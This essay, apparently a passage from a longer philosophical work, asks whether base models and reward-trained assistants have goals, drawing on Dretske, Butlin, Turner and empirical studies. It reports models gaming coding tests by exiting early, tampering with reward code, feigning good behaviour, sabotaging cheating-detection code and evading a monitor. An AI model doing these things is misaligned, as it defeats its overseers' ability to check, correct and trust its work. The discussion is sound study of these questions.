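Base models sometimes drift into very predictable text. In 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues searched for highly probable continuations under GPT-2, an early base model, and often got the same phrase repeated, with each repetition making the next more probable. Ordinary prediction explains this more simply than steering does, because a document that has already repeated a line three times is probably a chorus or a form and will probably repeat it again. When the researchers sampled tokens at random from the model's full probability distribution, repetition was about as rare as in human writing. If the model sought easy text, it would start these loops more often than real documents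 do, even under random sampling.

A network might still behave differently on text it generated than on any document it learned from. Pretraining would not correct this difference, but it also gives no reason to expect it.

### Characters and simulators

One of the two well-known sources of the character view is *Simulators*, a 2022 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous author Janus. Janus distinguishes the trained network, called the simulator, from the people and things its text describes, called simulacra. Janus compares the network to the laws of physics, which determine what a hungry mouse does next but are not themselves hungry.

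In their 2023 paper *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds recommend describing a chatbot as playing a part, and add that the model often hasn't settled on one part. In the game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. If a language model plays and we generate its last answer again, it may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. The model need not have chosen an object beforehand. Similarly, it may be writing for many possible characters at once, with the conversation gradually ruling some of them out.

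Even if we say that a base model has its characters' goals, those goals come second to prediction and last only as long as the text supports them. If a chess player in a story wants to win, but the text has shown that she is a beginner, a base model will probably have her make a beginner's mistake. Her aim affects the output only by changing what a player of her ability would be likely to do. If a new narrator takes over on the next page, her aim stops affecting the output.

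Butlin's argument about copies applies here. The model learned from complaint letters whose writers chose their words partly for the effect on a shop manager. It learned which words they used, but it didn't learn from its own results which words get refunds. Pretraining can still recruit a state that tracks whether a writer wants a refund, because writers who want refunds go on to use words like "unacceptable" and "manager". On the permissive reading of Dretske, such a state would be *about* a desire, but it need not be a desire itself, just as a historian can understand Napoleon's ambition without sharing it.

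The view is harder to defend when the character reasons at length. A prompt can have a base model write as a careful problem-solver, and a capable model may then produce reasoning that reaches the answer. Someone who thinks agency depends on present abilities could count this as pursuing a goal, for the same reasons that favour counting R1's distilled students. Only a theory that bases agency on a system's history rules this out from the start.

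### Preparing internal states for later tokens

Pretraining ignores what an emitted token leads to, but it does not ignore what an internal state leads to. Most language models are transformers, networks that build up a list of numbers called a hidden state at every token and let each position read the hidden states at earlier positions. When the network processes "the rat pressed the lever", the hidden state at "rat" affects the prediction of "pressed" and also the predictions after it. Backpropagation follows all these routes. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and θᵢ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at position i, then the gradient is

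∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, for all j ≥ i.

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the same position. The terms with j > i change the hidden state at one position so that it helps with later tokens.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much those later terms matter. An earlier state might help later predictions only because what is useful for the current prediction is also useful for later ones, which they call leaving breadcrumbs. Or the network might compute something that is no use for the current prediction because it will help with later ones, which they call pre-caching. To distinguish these possibilities, they trained some networks "myopically", leaving out the terms with j > i.

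The first experiment used an artificial task that made pre-caching worthwhile. At each step, a two-layer network received a random number x and a signal. When the signal was off, the network only had to repeat x, and when it was on, the network had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, which is hard to compute all at once. The ordinary network learned to compute sin(10x) for each number as it arrived. With the signal on 30 per cent of the time, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a network that always answered zero. The ordinary network still did this when the signal was on only 1 per cent of the time, although about nine in ten of the values were then never used.

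The effect was much smaller in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a network that could see only the current token. The myopic network therefore kept about 94 per cent of the reduction in loss that the ordinary network got from using earlier text. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a family of models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in the larger models. None of these models was trained on reward, so a network can compute things in advance without it.

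This may seem to make pretraining sensitive to instrumental value after all, since a hidden state can be useful for a later prediction and training takes that usefulness into account. The ordinary network even gives up a little accuracy on the present token to predict later tokens better. In a further test, a network that read the ordinary network's earlier states but was trained only to predict the present token reached a loss of 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary network.

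However, the same argument would imply that AlexNet has a goal. Backpropagation trains AlexNet's early layers to produce whatever helps its later layers classify the image. Passing information between positions in a transformer is much like passing it between layers. In both cases, one part of the computation produces something that another part uses, as when someone adding a column of figures writes down the digit to carry. The hidden state never changes which document the network is processing. Pre-caching gives some internal states the function of preparing for later predictions, but it does not train the model to bring about anything outside itself.

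### Planning in verse

The best-known evidence that models prepare further ahead comes from a rhyme. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the group found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the end of the first line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the middle of the line as well as its end.

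Claude 3.5 Haiku is an assistant that Anthropic trained further after pretraining, not a base model, so the result does not show what pretraining alone produces. Maar and colleagues also point out that the result rests on a few examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check.

They therefore studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and tuned versions. For each pair of rhymes, they computed the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with the other. They then added this difference to the model's activity at one position near the end of a new first line. Before the change, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After it, the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In another test, they removed the first line and the last word of the second,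 then had the model supply the last word again. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line was already leading up to the rhyme. The base versions rhymed less well than the tuned ones.

Changing a model's activity at the rhyming word might only change what it later retrieves from that word. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether the information had moved forward to the line break, just before the second line, by replacing the hidden state there with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, this switched the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. It had almost no effect in the other 13 models, even though a probe could often read the coming rhyme from the same position in the larger ones. Those models seem to have retrieved the rhyme from the rhyming word when it was needed. On ordinary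 text, probes that tried to predict a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a similar view of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models that planned had features for an upcoming word, such as "accountant", that led them to write "an" rather than "a" before it. The ability to plan grew with size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets.

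*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of a base model with its tuned version. It counts a model as planning for a later token if an internal feature already favours that token, and if suppressing the feature removes the planned token and changes both the next token and some of those in between. On the carrot couplet, the tuned version of the small model Gemma-2-2B ended its line with "a crunchy habit" but showed no sign of planning it.

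Nainani and colleagues then took 60 short programming tasks that the tuned model solved. It clearly planned its answers to 13 and clearly improvised its answers to 11. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It still planned, but sometimes badly. When asked for the *n*th tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, it had features for the "2" in this formula and also for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. They conclude that tuning refines planning and does not create it. The tuned model's perfect score means little, since they chose the tasks because it could do them, but the two competing formulas do show planning in a model that had only learned to predict.

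Does a planned word amount to a goal? Consider how a pure predictor would handle the carrot couplet. Suppose that after "His hunger was", poets heading for "rabbit" write "like" 60 per cent of the time, while those heading for "habit" write it 10 per cent of the time. If the first line makes "rabbit" 70 per cent likely and "habit" 30 per cent, the best prediction for "like" is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

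If someone suppresses the network's expectation of "rabbit", the probability of "like" falls to 0.10 and the line takes a different course. Lindsey's group observed this change in the line, which the calculation produces without any aim of reaching "rabbit". The poets chose their middle words to reach a rhyme, so a network has to anticipate the rhyme to predict those words well. A base model's planning would go beyond prediction only if it chose "like" more often than the poets did because that made a good ending easier to reach. None of these experiments measured whether it does.

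### Whether there are stable dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models represent the world, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. On the view they call interpretationism, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, whatever goes on inside it. They answer the worry that a language model can only write by arguing that a person who could act only through text could still have desires. They take more seriously the worry that a small change to a prompt can make a model behave very differently, so that no single goal seems to unite its outputs.

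They suggest two replies but don't choose between them. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varied behavior.

Neither reply does much to show that a base model has goals. Pretraining never rewarded it for pleasing anyone, so the only candidate for a goal behind all its outputs is accurate prediction. That is a return to Dung's view and its difficulty with the calculator. The reply that each conversation is a separate agent becomes the character view, and a base model's characters are even less settled than an assistant's because nothing in its training favoured one character over the rest. Goldstein and Levinstein's main evidence of planned action also comes from assistants. In one study, a version of ChatGPT that had received offers to split some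 money made more generous offers when it became the one proposing the split.

Asking a base model what it prefers doesn't help much either. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that even their larger base models tended to agree with the user's stated views. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist ran a similar test on OpenAI's base models and found no such tendency at any size. The questions were written as conversations between a person and an assistant, so a base model's answer was its prediction of what the assistant in such a document would say. Models trained on different text could easily make different predictions without wanting anyone's approval.

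Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report more stability, but in beliefs rather than goals. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and asked about each case in 16 ways. For the most capable models, a single number representing the model's estimate of the probability of disease predicted most of its answers and decisions. It worked much less well for weaker models. The prompts often stated how bad a mistake would be, so the goal came from the user and the model only had to supply the estimate. A system can evidently have steady estimates without any steady aim of its own. The study used instruction-following models, and base models may not do as well.

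### Beliefs without desires

Dretske's own theory gives an odd result for base models. Pretraining recruits internal states to control outputs, so by his conditions the outputs are actions and the states behind them are at least simple beliefs. But he tied the rat's desire to a result of pressing the lever, namely food, and nothing in pretraining plays that part. A base model would then act on its beliefs without wanting anything. Butlin avoids this by denying that the outputs are actions, which seems the better choice, since it is hard to say what an action is for if the system has no desires.

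On either version, pretraining gives a base model functions but no goals of its own. The whole network has the function of predicting text, and some of its states have the narrower functions of tracking what a writer wants or preparing for a later word. Calling prediction the model's goal is acceptable in Dung's minimal sense, but it doesn't follow that the model will act to make prediction easier.

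A base model's text can be harmful and effective even though the model has no goal. If the model continues a swindler's letter, the result may deceive a reader just as effectively as the swindler would have, because swindlers chose such phrases for their effect and the model learned to reproduce them. Under a theory based on learning, the aim of deceiving belongs to the people who wrote the original letters. If developers then trained the model on whether its own letters brought in money, that aim would begin to belong to the model as well.

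## What follows for the goals of reward-trained assistants

Suppose developers train a base model to repair faulty software. The model edits the code, a script runs a set of tests, and the model gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. On Butlin's view, this can give the resulting assistant a goal, because the training makes early edits more or less probable depending on what they lead to. The assistant might aim at the reward itself, which is the number the script outputs, or at the outcome the reward tracked, such as working code. Or the training may have strengthened a trait, such as thoroughness, or a whole character who has that trait.

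During training, these goals usually lead to the same edits. They lead to different behaviour if the assistant discovers that it can alter the script's report. An assistant that aimed at the reward would alter the report and leave the code broken. One that aimed at working code would finish the repair even if the script had crashed. A thorough assistant would also finish the repair, but it would be just as careful with a task that had never earned a reward, such as checking the dates in a letter. The outcome itself could be either working code or passed tests, and an assistant that aimed only to pass the tests might write code that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers.

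### What the training responds to

Ludwig reports that Dretske identified a pure desire for a result R with a tendency for links to form when a movement results in R. In the assistant, the reward determines which connections training strengthens, even when the reward is wrong. Training strengthens the connections behind a bad edit if a fault in the script gives it a reward of 1, and doesn't strengthen those behind a perfect repair if the script gives it 0. Taken literally, then, Dretske's definition implies that what the assistant desires is the reward itself.

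The same reasoning would give an odd account of the rat. Food affects a rat's later pressing only through signals in its brain. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever for a weak electric current to certain brain areas, without any food. Yet a rat that presses for food seems to want food, not the brain signals that food causes. If we can pick out food in the rat's case, we can pick out passed tests or working code in the assistant's. But if a good repair, a passed test and a reward of 1 occurred together in every successful episode, we can't tell from those episodes which of them was R. Stich raised the same difficulty about beliefs.

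A trait such as thoroughness can't be R, because R is a result of what a system does and a trait is a way of doing it. On Dretske's account, thoroughness would be a set of connections that a desire helped to form. The system wouldn't want thoroughness itself, just as the rat doesn't want its habit of pressing. Reward may still strengthen traits, but a trait explains behavior differently from the way a desire does.

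Dretske's account also has trouble with long tasks. *Content, intention, and explanation* objects that even if the account explains individual behaviours, some sequences make sense only because their parts contribute to a goal. An assistant may need dozens of commands to make a repair, and the final reward could strengthen each of them without giving the assistant any state that represents a finished repair. Butlin's account handles such tasks better because it concerns learning how one step leads to another.

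### What remains when training stops

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's idea into a full theory of desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the theory holds that to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. Desires usually also cause action and pleasure, but they don't have to. The theory therefore implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel could want a sunny day if representing sunshine drove its reward-based learning, which critics find hard to accept.

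Some evidence suggests that reward can occur without pleasure. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan describes a 1991 study in which heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that they rated as worthless, but would not do so for saline. Tan applies Schroeder's theory of desire to actor-critic systems, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic evaluates how things are going and supplies a learning signal. Tan concludes that such systems can plausibly have desires.

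The theory is harder to apply to an assistant, because the network doesn't contain the process that makes something a reward. A rat's own brain treats food as a reward, but in the coding example a script determines what counts as success and a separate program changes the weights. Some training algorithms add a critic, but others don't, and a released model doesn't need one. We could say that the desire belongs to the network and the training program together, but users deal only with the network.

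On Schroeder's theory, a released assistant with frozen weights usually has no desires, even if it had some during training. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) explains how the theory allows a sleeping person to have desires. A standing desire is a way the reward system is organised, not a signal passing through it, much as a light bulb stays connected to its switch when it is off. The released assistant usually lacks that kind of organisation, because nothing it encounters will produce a reward or change its weights.

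Pober would identify desires with what the reward system *expects* to be rewarding, not with what it treats as a reward on receipt. He imagines Marge, who is sure she will hate frog legs, tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. On the original theory, she seems to have wanted frog legs before she tasted any, but on Pober's she did not. His revision helps a little with assistants, because a network might learn to estimate how well a task is going, and those estimates could remain in its weights. But these expectations would be left over from a reward process that no longer runs, and it is doubtful whether that is enough for a desire.

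Butlin's less demanding notion of a goal applies more easily to a released assistant, which can no longer learn from rewards. Past rewards still explain why the assistant runs the tests before it replies. It is therefore more accurate to say that it keeps goals from its training than that it keeps desires in Schroeder's sense.

Some philosophers define desire by present dispositions, so on their view an agent can have desires without a reward system or a particular history. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents in which a language model reads and updates a file of observations and plans, and argues that a wide range of theories imply that such agents have desires. One agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident of its simulated town and asked what activities they would like. Its goal came from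 a sentence rather than a reward, although reward training may help explain why a model acts on such sentences. Some of an assistant's goals may therefore come from what its user has just written.

### Turner's argument about reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI researcher Alex Turner, argues that reward shapes a system without generally becoming its aim, though the word "reward" can suggest that the system wants rewards. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting a reward without completing the task to completing the task without a reward. Common sense takes rewards to change behaviour only through conscious expectations of similar rewards, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out in its review of *Three Faces of Desire*, the 2004 book in which Schroeder set out his theory. Reinforcement learning needs no such expectations.

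He imagines a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. When the robot succeeds, its internal states are responding to rubbish and bins, and the reward strengthens the connections from those states to its movements. No thought about the button helped it succeed, so the reward doesn't strengthen any such thought. A more capable robot might later work out what the button does, but by then its training has disposed it to tidy up. It could also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying, which gives it a reason not to press it.

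Some people object that training selects systems that earn high rewards, so it should eventually produce systems that seek them. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's target is always the only red object in the room, a robot that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks rewards. Some theorems show that certain algorithms end up with the most rewarding behaviour possible, but Turner answers that they assume the system tries every action, and a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

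The argument does not extend easily to systems that plan. If a program predicts the reward for each possible sequence of actions and picks the best sequence, it aims at reward in a straightforward sense. Turner limits his post to methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without such planning. These include the usual methods for language models, but he has since acknowledged another difficulty with those models. Their pretraining text describes graders, rewards and machines that pursue rewards. When reward training starts, a model can therefore already reason about what a grader will accept, and rewards can strengthen that reasoning.

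Training makes a model attend more to the grader only if doing so succeeds more often than attending to the task, which is most likely when the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a model trying to fix code thinks about the fault in 99 per cent of its attempts, and half of these succeed. In the other 1 per cent it thinks about what the grader will accept, and 80 per cent of these succeed. If developers repeatedly train the model on its successes, each round multiplies the odds of thinking about the grader by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and after ten rounds the model does so in about 53 per cent of its attempts. If both kinds of thinking succeeded equally often, the proportions would not change.

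Even a model that thinks about its grader need not be a reward optimiser. Turner distinguishes seeking reward for its own sake from specification gaming, which is earning it in an unintended way, such as by writing the expected answers into the code. He thinks almost all the cheating observed in language models is specification gaming. In a 2024 experiment, Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating, then gave them a chance to edit the code that calculated their reward. The models edited it fewer than 50 times in about 33,000 trials, which fits Turner's view. But a comparison model without this training never edited it in 100,000 trials, so learning to cheat on the earlier tasks did occasionally lead models to tamper with the reward itself.

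### The coin and the keys

A 2022 experiment shows how training can leave a system's goal ambiguous. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so

P(reward | reach the coin) = P(reward | reach the right-hand end) = 1.

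When the researchers moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It became much rarer when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, because heading for the coin then earned more reward than running to the end.

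Langosco and colleagues said the network had learned the goal of reaching the end of the level, because that was what it pursued. Butlin could say that its goal was still to earn the reward for the coin, since its learning functioned to promote that feedback, and that it failed in the altered levels. These descriptions don't really conflict, because Butlin's would give the standard that training set, while Langosco and colleagues were describing the behaviour it produced.

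In another of their games, opening a chest earned a reward and required a key. The training levels had more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. In new levels with more keys than chests, the network often collected keys it could never use. Keys had been valuable in training only as a means to reward, and the network had learned to collect them because of that value. Learning can therefore be sensitive to instrumental value even when the behaviour it produces is not.

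These were small networks that learned a single game from scratch. A language model can read an instruction to fetch the coin, so assistants may not make the same mistake. But the experiments show that a system can skillfully pursue something other than what its designers rewarded, and even something other than reward.

### Whether cheating spreads

If reward training gave an assistant only the goal of earning rewards, one that learned to cheat on coding tests should cheat wherever that earned rewards and otherwise behave normally. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to cheat could also change a model's other behavior. They taught a pretrained model about ways of cheating, through extra documents or prompts, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in its real training.

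The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit early so the tests appeared to pass. It also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the tests, in ways that training had not rewarded. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the code about 12 per cent of the time.

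*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, follows up this study outside Anthropic's production training. It reports some of the same effect, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to Anthropic's tasks.

Bad conduct can spread from a narrow task to other situations without learning from consequences. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* discusses a 2025 study by Mia Taylor and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks such as writing poetry. Some of the models then produced fantasies about establishing a dictatorship or encouraged users to do harmful things. The training was supervised, so the models had not learned from the results of their own cheating. Bad conduct after reward training therefore doesn't always come from a goal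 that the reward instilled.

The 2026 post suggests that the models are inferring a role. It points to a finding in the Anthropic study that the spread largely stopped if the prompts during training said that cheating was acceptable, even though the model cheated just as much. Suppose we think of training as evidence about the kind of character who would write such a reply, and give a dishonest character a starting probability of 5 per cent. A dishonest character cheats 80 per cent of the time, and an honest one only 1 per cent of the time. After one instance of cheating, the probability that the character is dishonest is

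(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.81.

If the prompt allows cheating, an honest character might cheat 70 per cent of the time, and the probability is then only about 0.06. Gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the comparison explains how the same cheating and the same rewards could have such different effects.

### Assistants as characters

In February 2026 Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic generalised this idea in *The persona selection model*. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, we should predict an assistant's behaviour in a new situation by asking what that character would do. They leave open whether only the character has goals or the network also has its own.

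A 2025 study by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in a narrow area, it began to give harmful answers in others. They found an internal feature that became more active after this training. In ordinary text, this feature responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made the model's answers worse, and reducing it made them better. They also found that reinforcement learning on wrong answers could make a reasoning model misbehave more generally.

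On the permissive reading of Dretske, a base model can have states about what a character wants without wanting the same thing itself. Reward training can change the role of such a state. Suppose a state S represents a helpful expert and makes the network check its work and use formal language. If checking leads to more correct answers, and only correctness is rewarded, training will strengthen S. Formal language will also become more common, although it didn't contribute to the reward. Similarly, a heart makes noise as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Correct answers could therefore become a goal of the assistant, while formal language would be a side effect of strengthening S.

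An assistant's character may include some aims that reward supported and others that came along with them. Suppose developers reward an assistant for careful medical answers, and it also says that it wants to protect forests. The medical rewards may explain why the assistant took on this character, but protecting forests is not a goal it got from reward. The aim may still affect what the assistant does, so an account based on present dispositions could count it as a real goal. An account based on reward would trace it to the people whose writing supplied the character.

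### New abilities or existing ones

The idea that later training selects from what pretraining produced also bears on a dispute about reasoning. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes them use their existing ones more reliably. They compared base models with versions trained on checkable answers, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

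1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. In one comparison, each model had 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes successful lines of reasoning more likely and can narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

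Other researchers disputed this. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that base models often reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer, on more varied tasks, and it solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved. But they started from a distilled reasoning model, not a base model.

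An experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues suggests a middle position. They taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two operations in a row. The model got better at applying longer sequences it had never practised, but supervised training on the same combinations did not produce this improvement. Combining existing skills in this way can reasonably count as a new ability, although the model already had the individual skills.

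A different experiment poses a bigger problem for inferring a goal from a reward. Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, regardless of its answers. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Models from two other families gained little or nothing. The researchers traced the effect to a feature of the training algorithm that favours outputs which are already probable, and others found signs that many of the test problems were in the Qwen models' pretraining data. Whatever the full explanation, correct answers became more common even though the rewards did not depend on correctness. On Dretske's or Butlin's account, those rewards could not have given the model the goal of answering correctly.

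### Why a small change can matter

Reinforcement learning also seems to change few of a model's weights. Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that it changed 5 to 30 per cent of them in the models they examined, and that training only those weights from the start produced nearly the same model. Rounding may partly explain this. In a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so a much smaller change to a weight of 1 is rounded away. Hanqing Zhu and colleagues argued that this makes the changes look more concentrated than they are. Either way, the changes are small compared with those of pretraining.

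A small change can still have a large effect if it alters which states control the output. Suppose a base model has a state C, with activity 1, that indicates a mistake in the last line of a proof. The model must continue with either "therefore", which has a score of 3, or "wait", whose score is the weight w of its connection to C. The probability of "wait" is then

1 / (1 + e^(3 − w)).

If w is 1, the model writes "wait" about 12 per cent of the time and otherwise builds on the mistake. If reward training raises w to 5, it writes "wait" about 88 per cent of the time, and the rest of the proof is likely to be different. The model could recognise the mistake before this training, but that seldom affected what it wrote.

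Dretske's rat changed in much the same way. It could already see the light and press the lever before the experimenter rewarded it, and the training connected the two. So even if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning adds few abilities, it may still give a model goals by changing which of its existing states control its output.

### Inferring motives from behaviour

People who study a finished assistant usually see its behaviour and perhaps its written reasoning, but not its training. Suppose an assistant breaks into the computer that marks its test, studies how the scoring program works and leaves the answers alone. An observer might conclude that it wanted to understand the scorer more than to steal the answers. Records showing that developers had rewarded it for learning about scorers would support this reading. If developers had never rewarded this, its interest more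 probably came from pretraining or the task's instructions.

But even a complete record may not tell us whether a system is pursuing an aim or following a habit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside. The dog may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. To find out, we could watch what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical.

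Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been planning to deceive the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing more harshly about people of some nationalities. We know exactly what the researchers rewarded, but both explanations fit it. Changing the circumstances would tell us more, since the model would seem to have a plan if it wrote openly about nationality when it had good evidence that the monitor was off.

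A test like this can show what an assistant does now without settling which goal its training gave it. Suppose that during training in the coding example, the tests passed exactly when the code worked. If the assistant later faces a case where the two conflict, users will learn something from its choice about what to expect. But the choice may not reveal a goal it already had, because nothing in its training distinguished passing the tests from producing working code. The rewards may have given it no more definite goal than "pass the tests or make the code work", just as the state of Stich's bird may have indicated nothing more definite than "monarch or viceroy".
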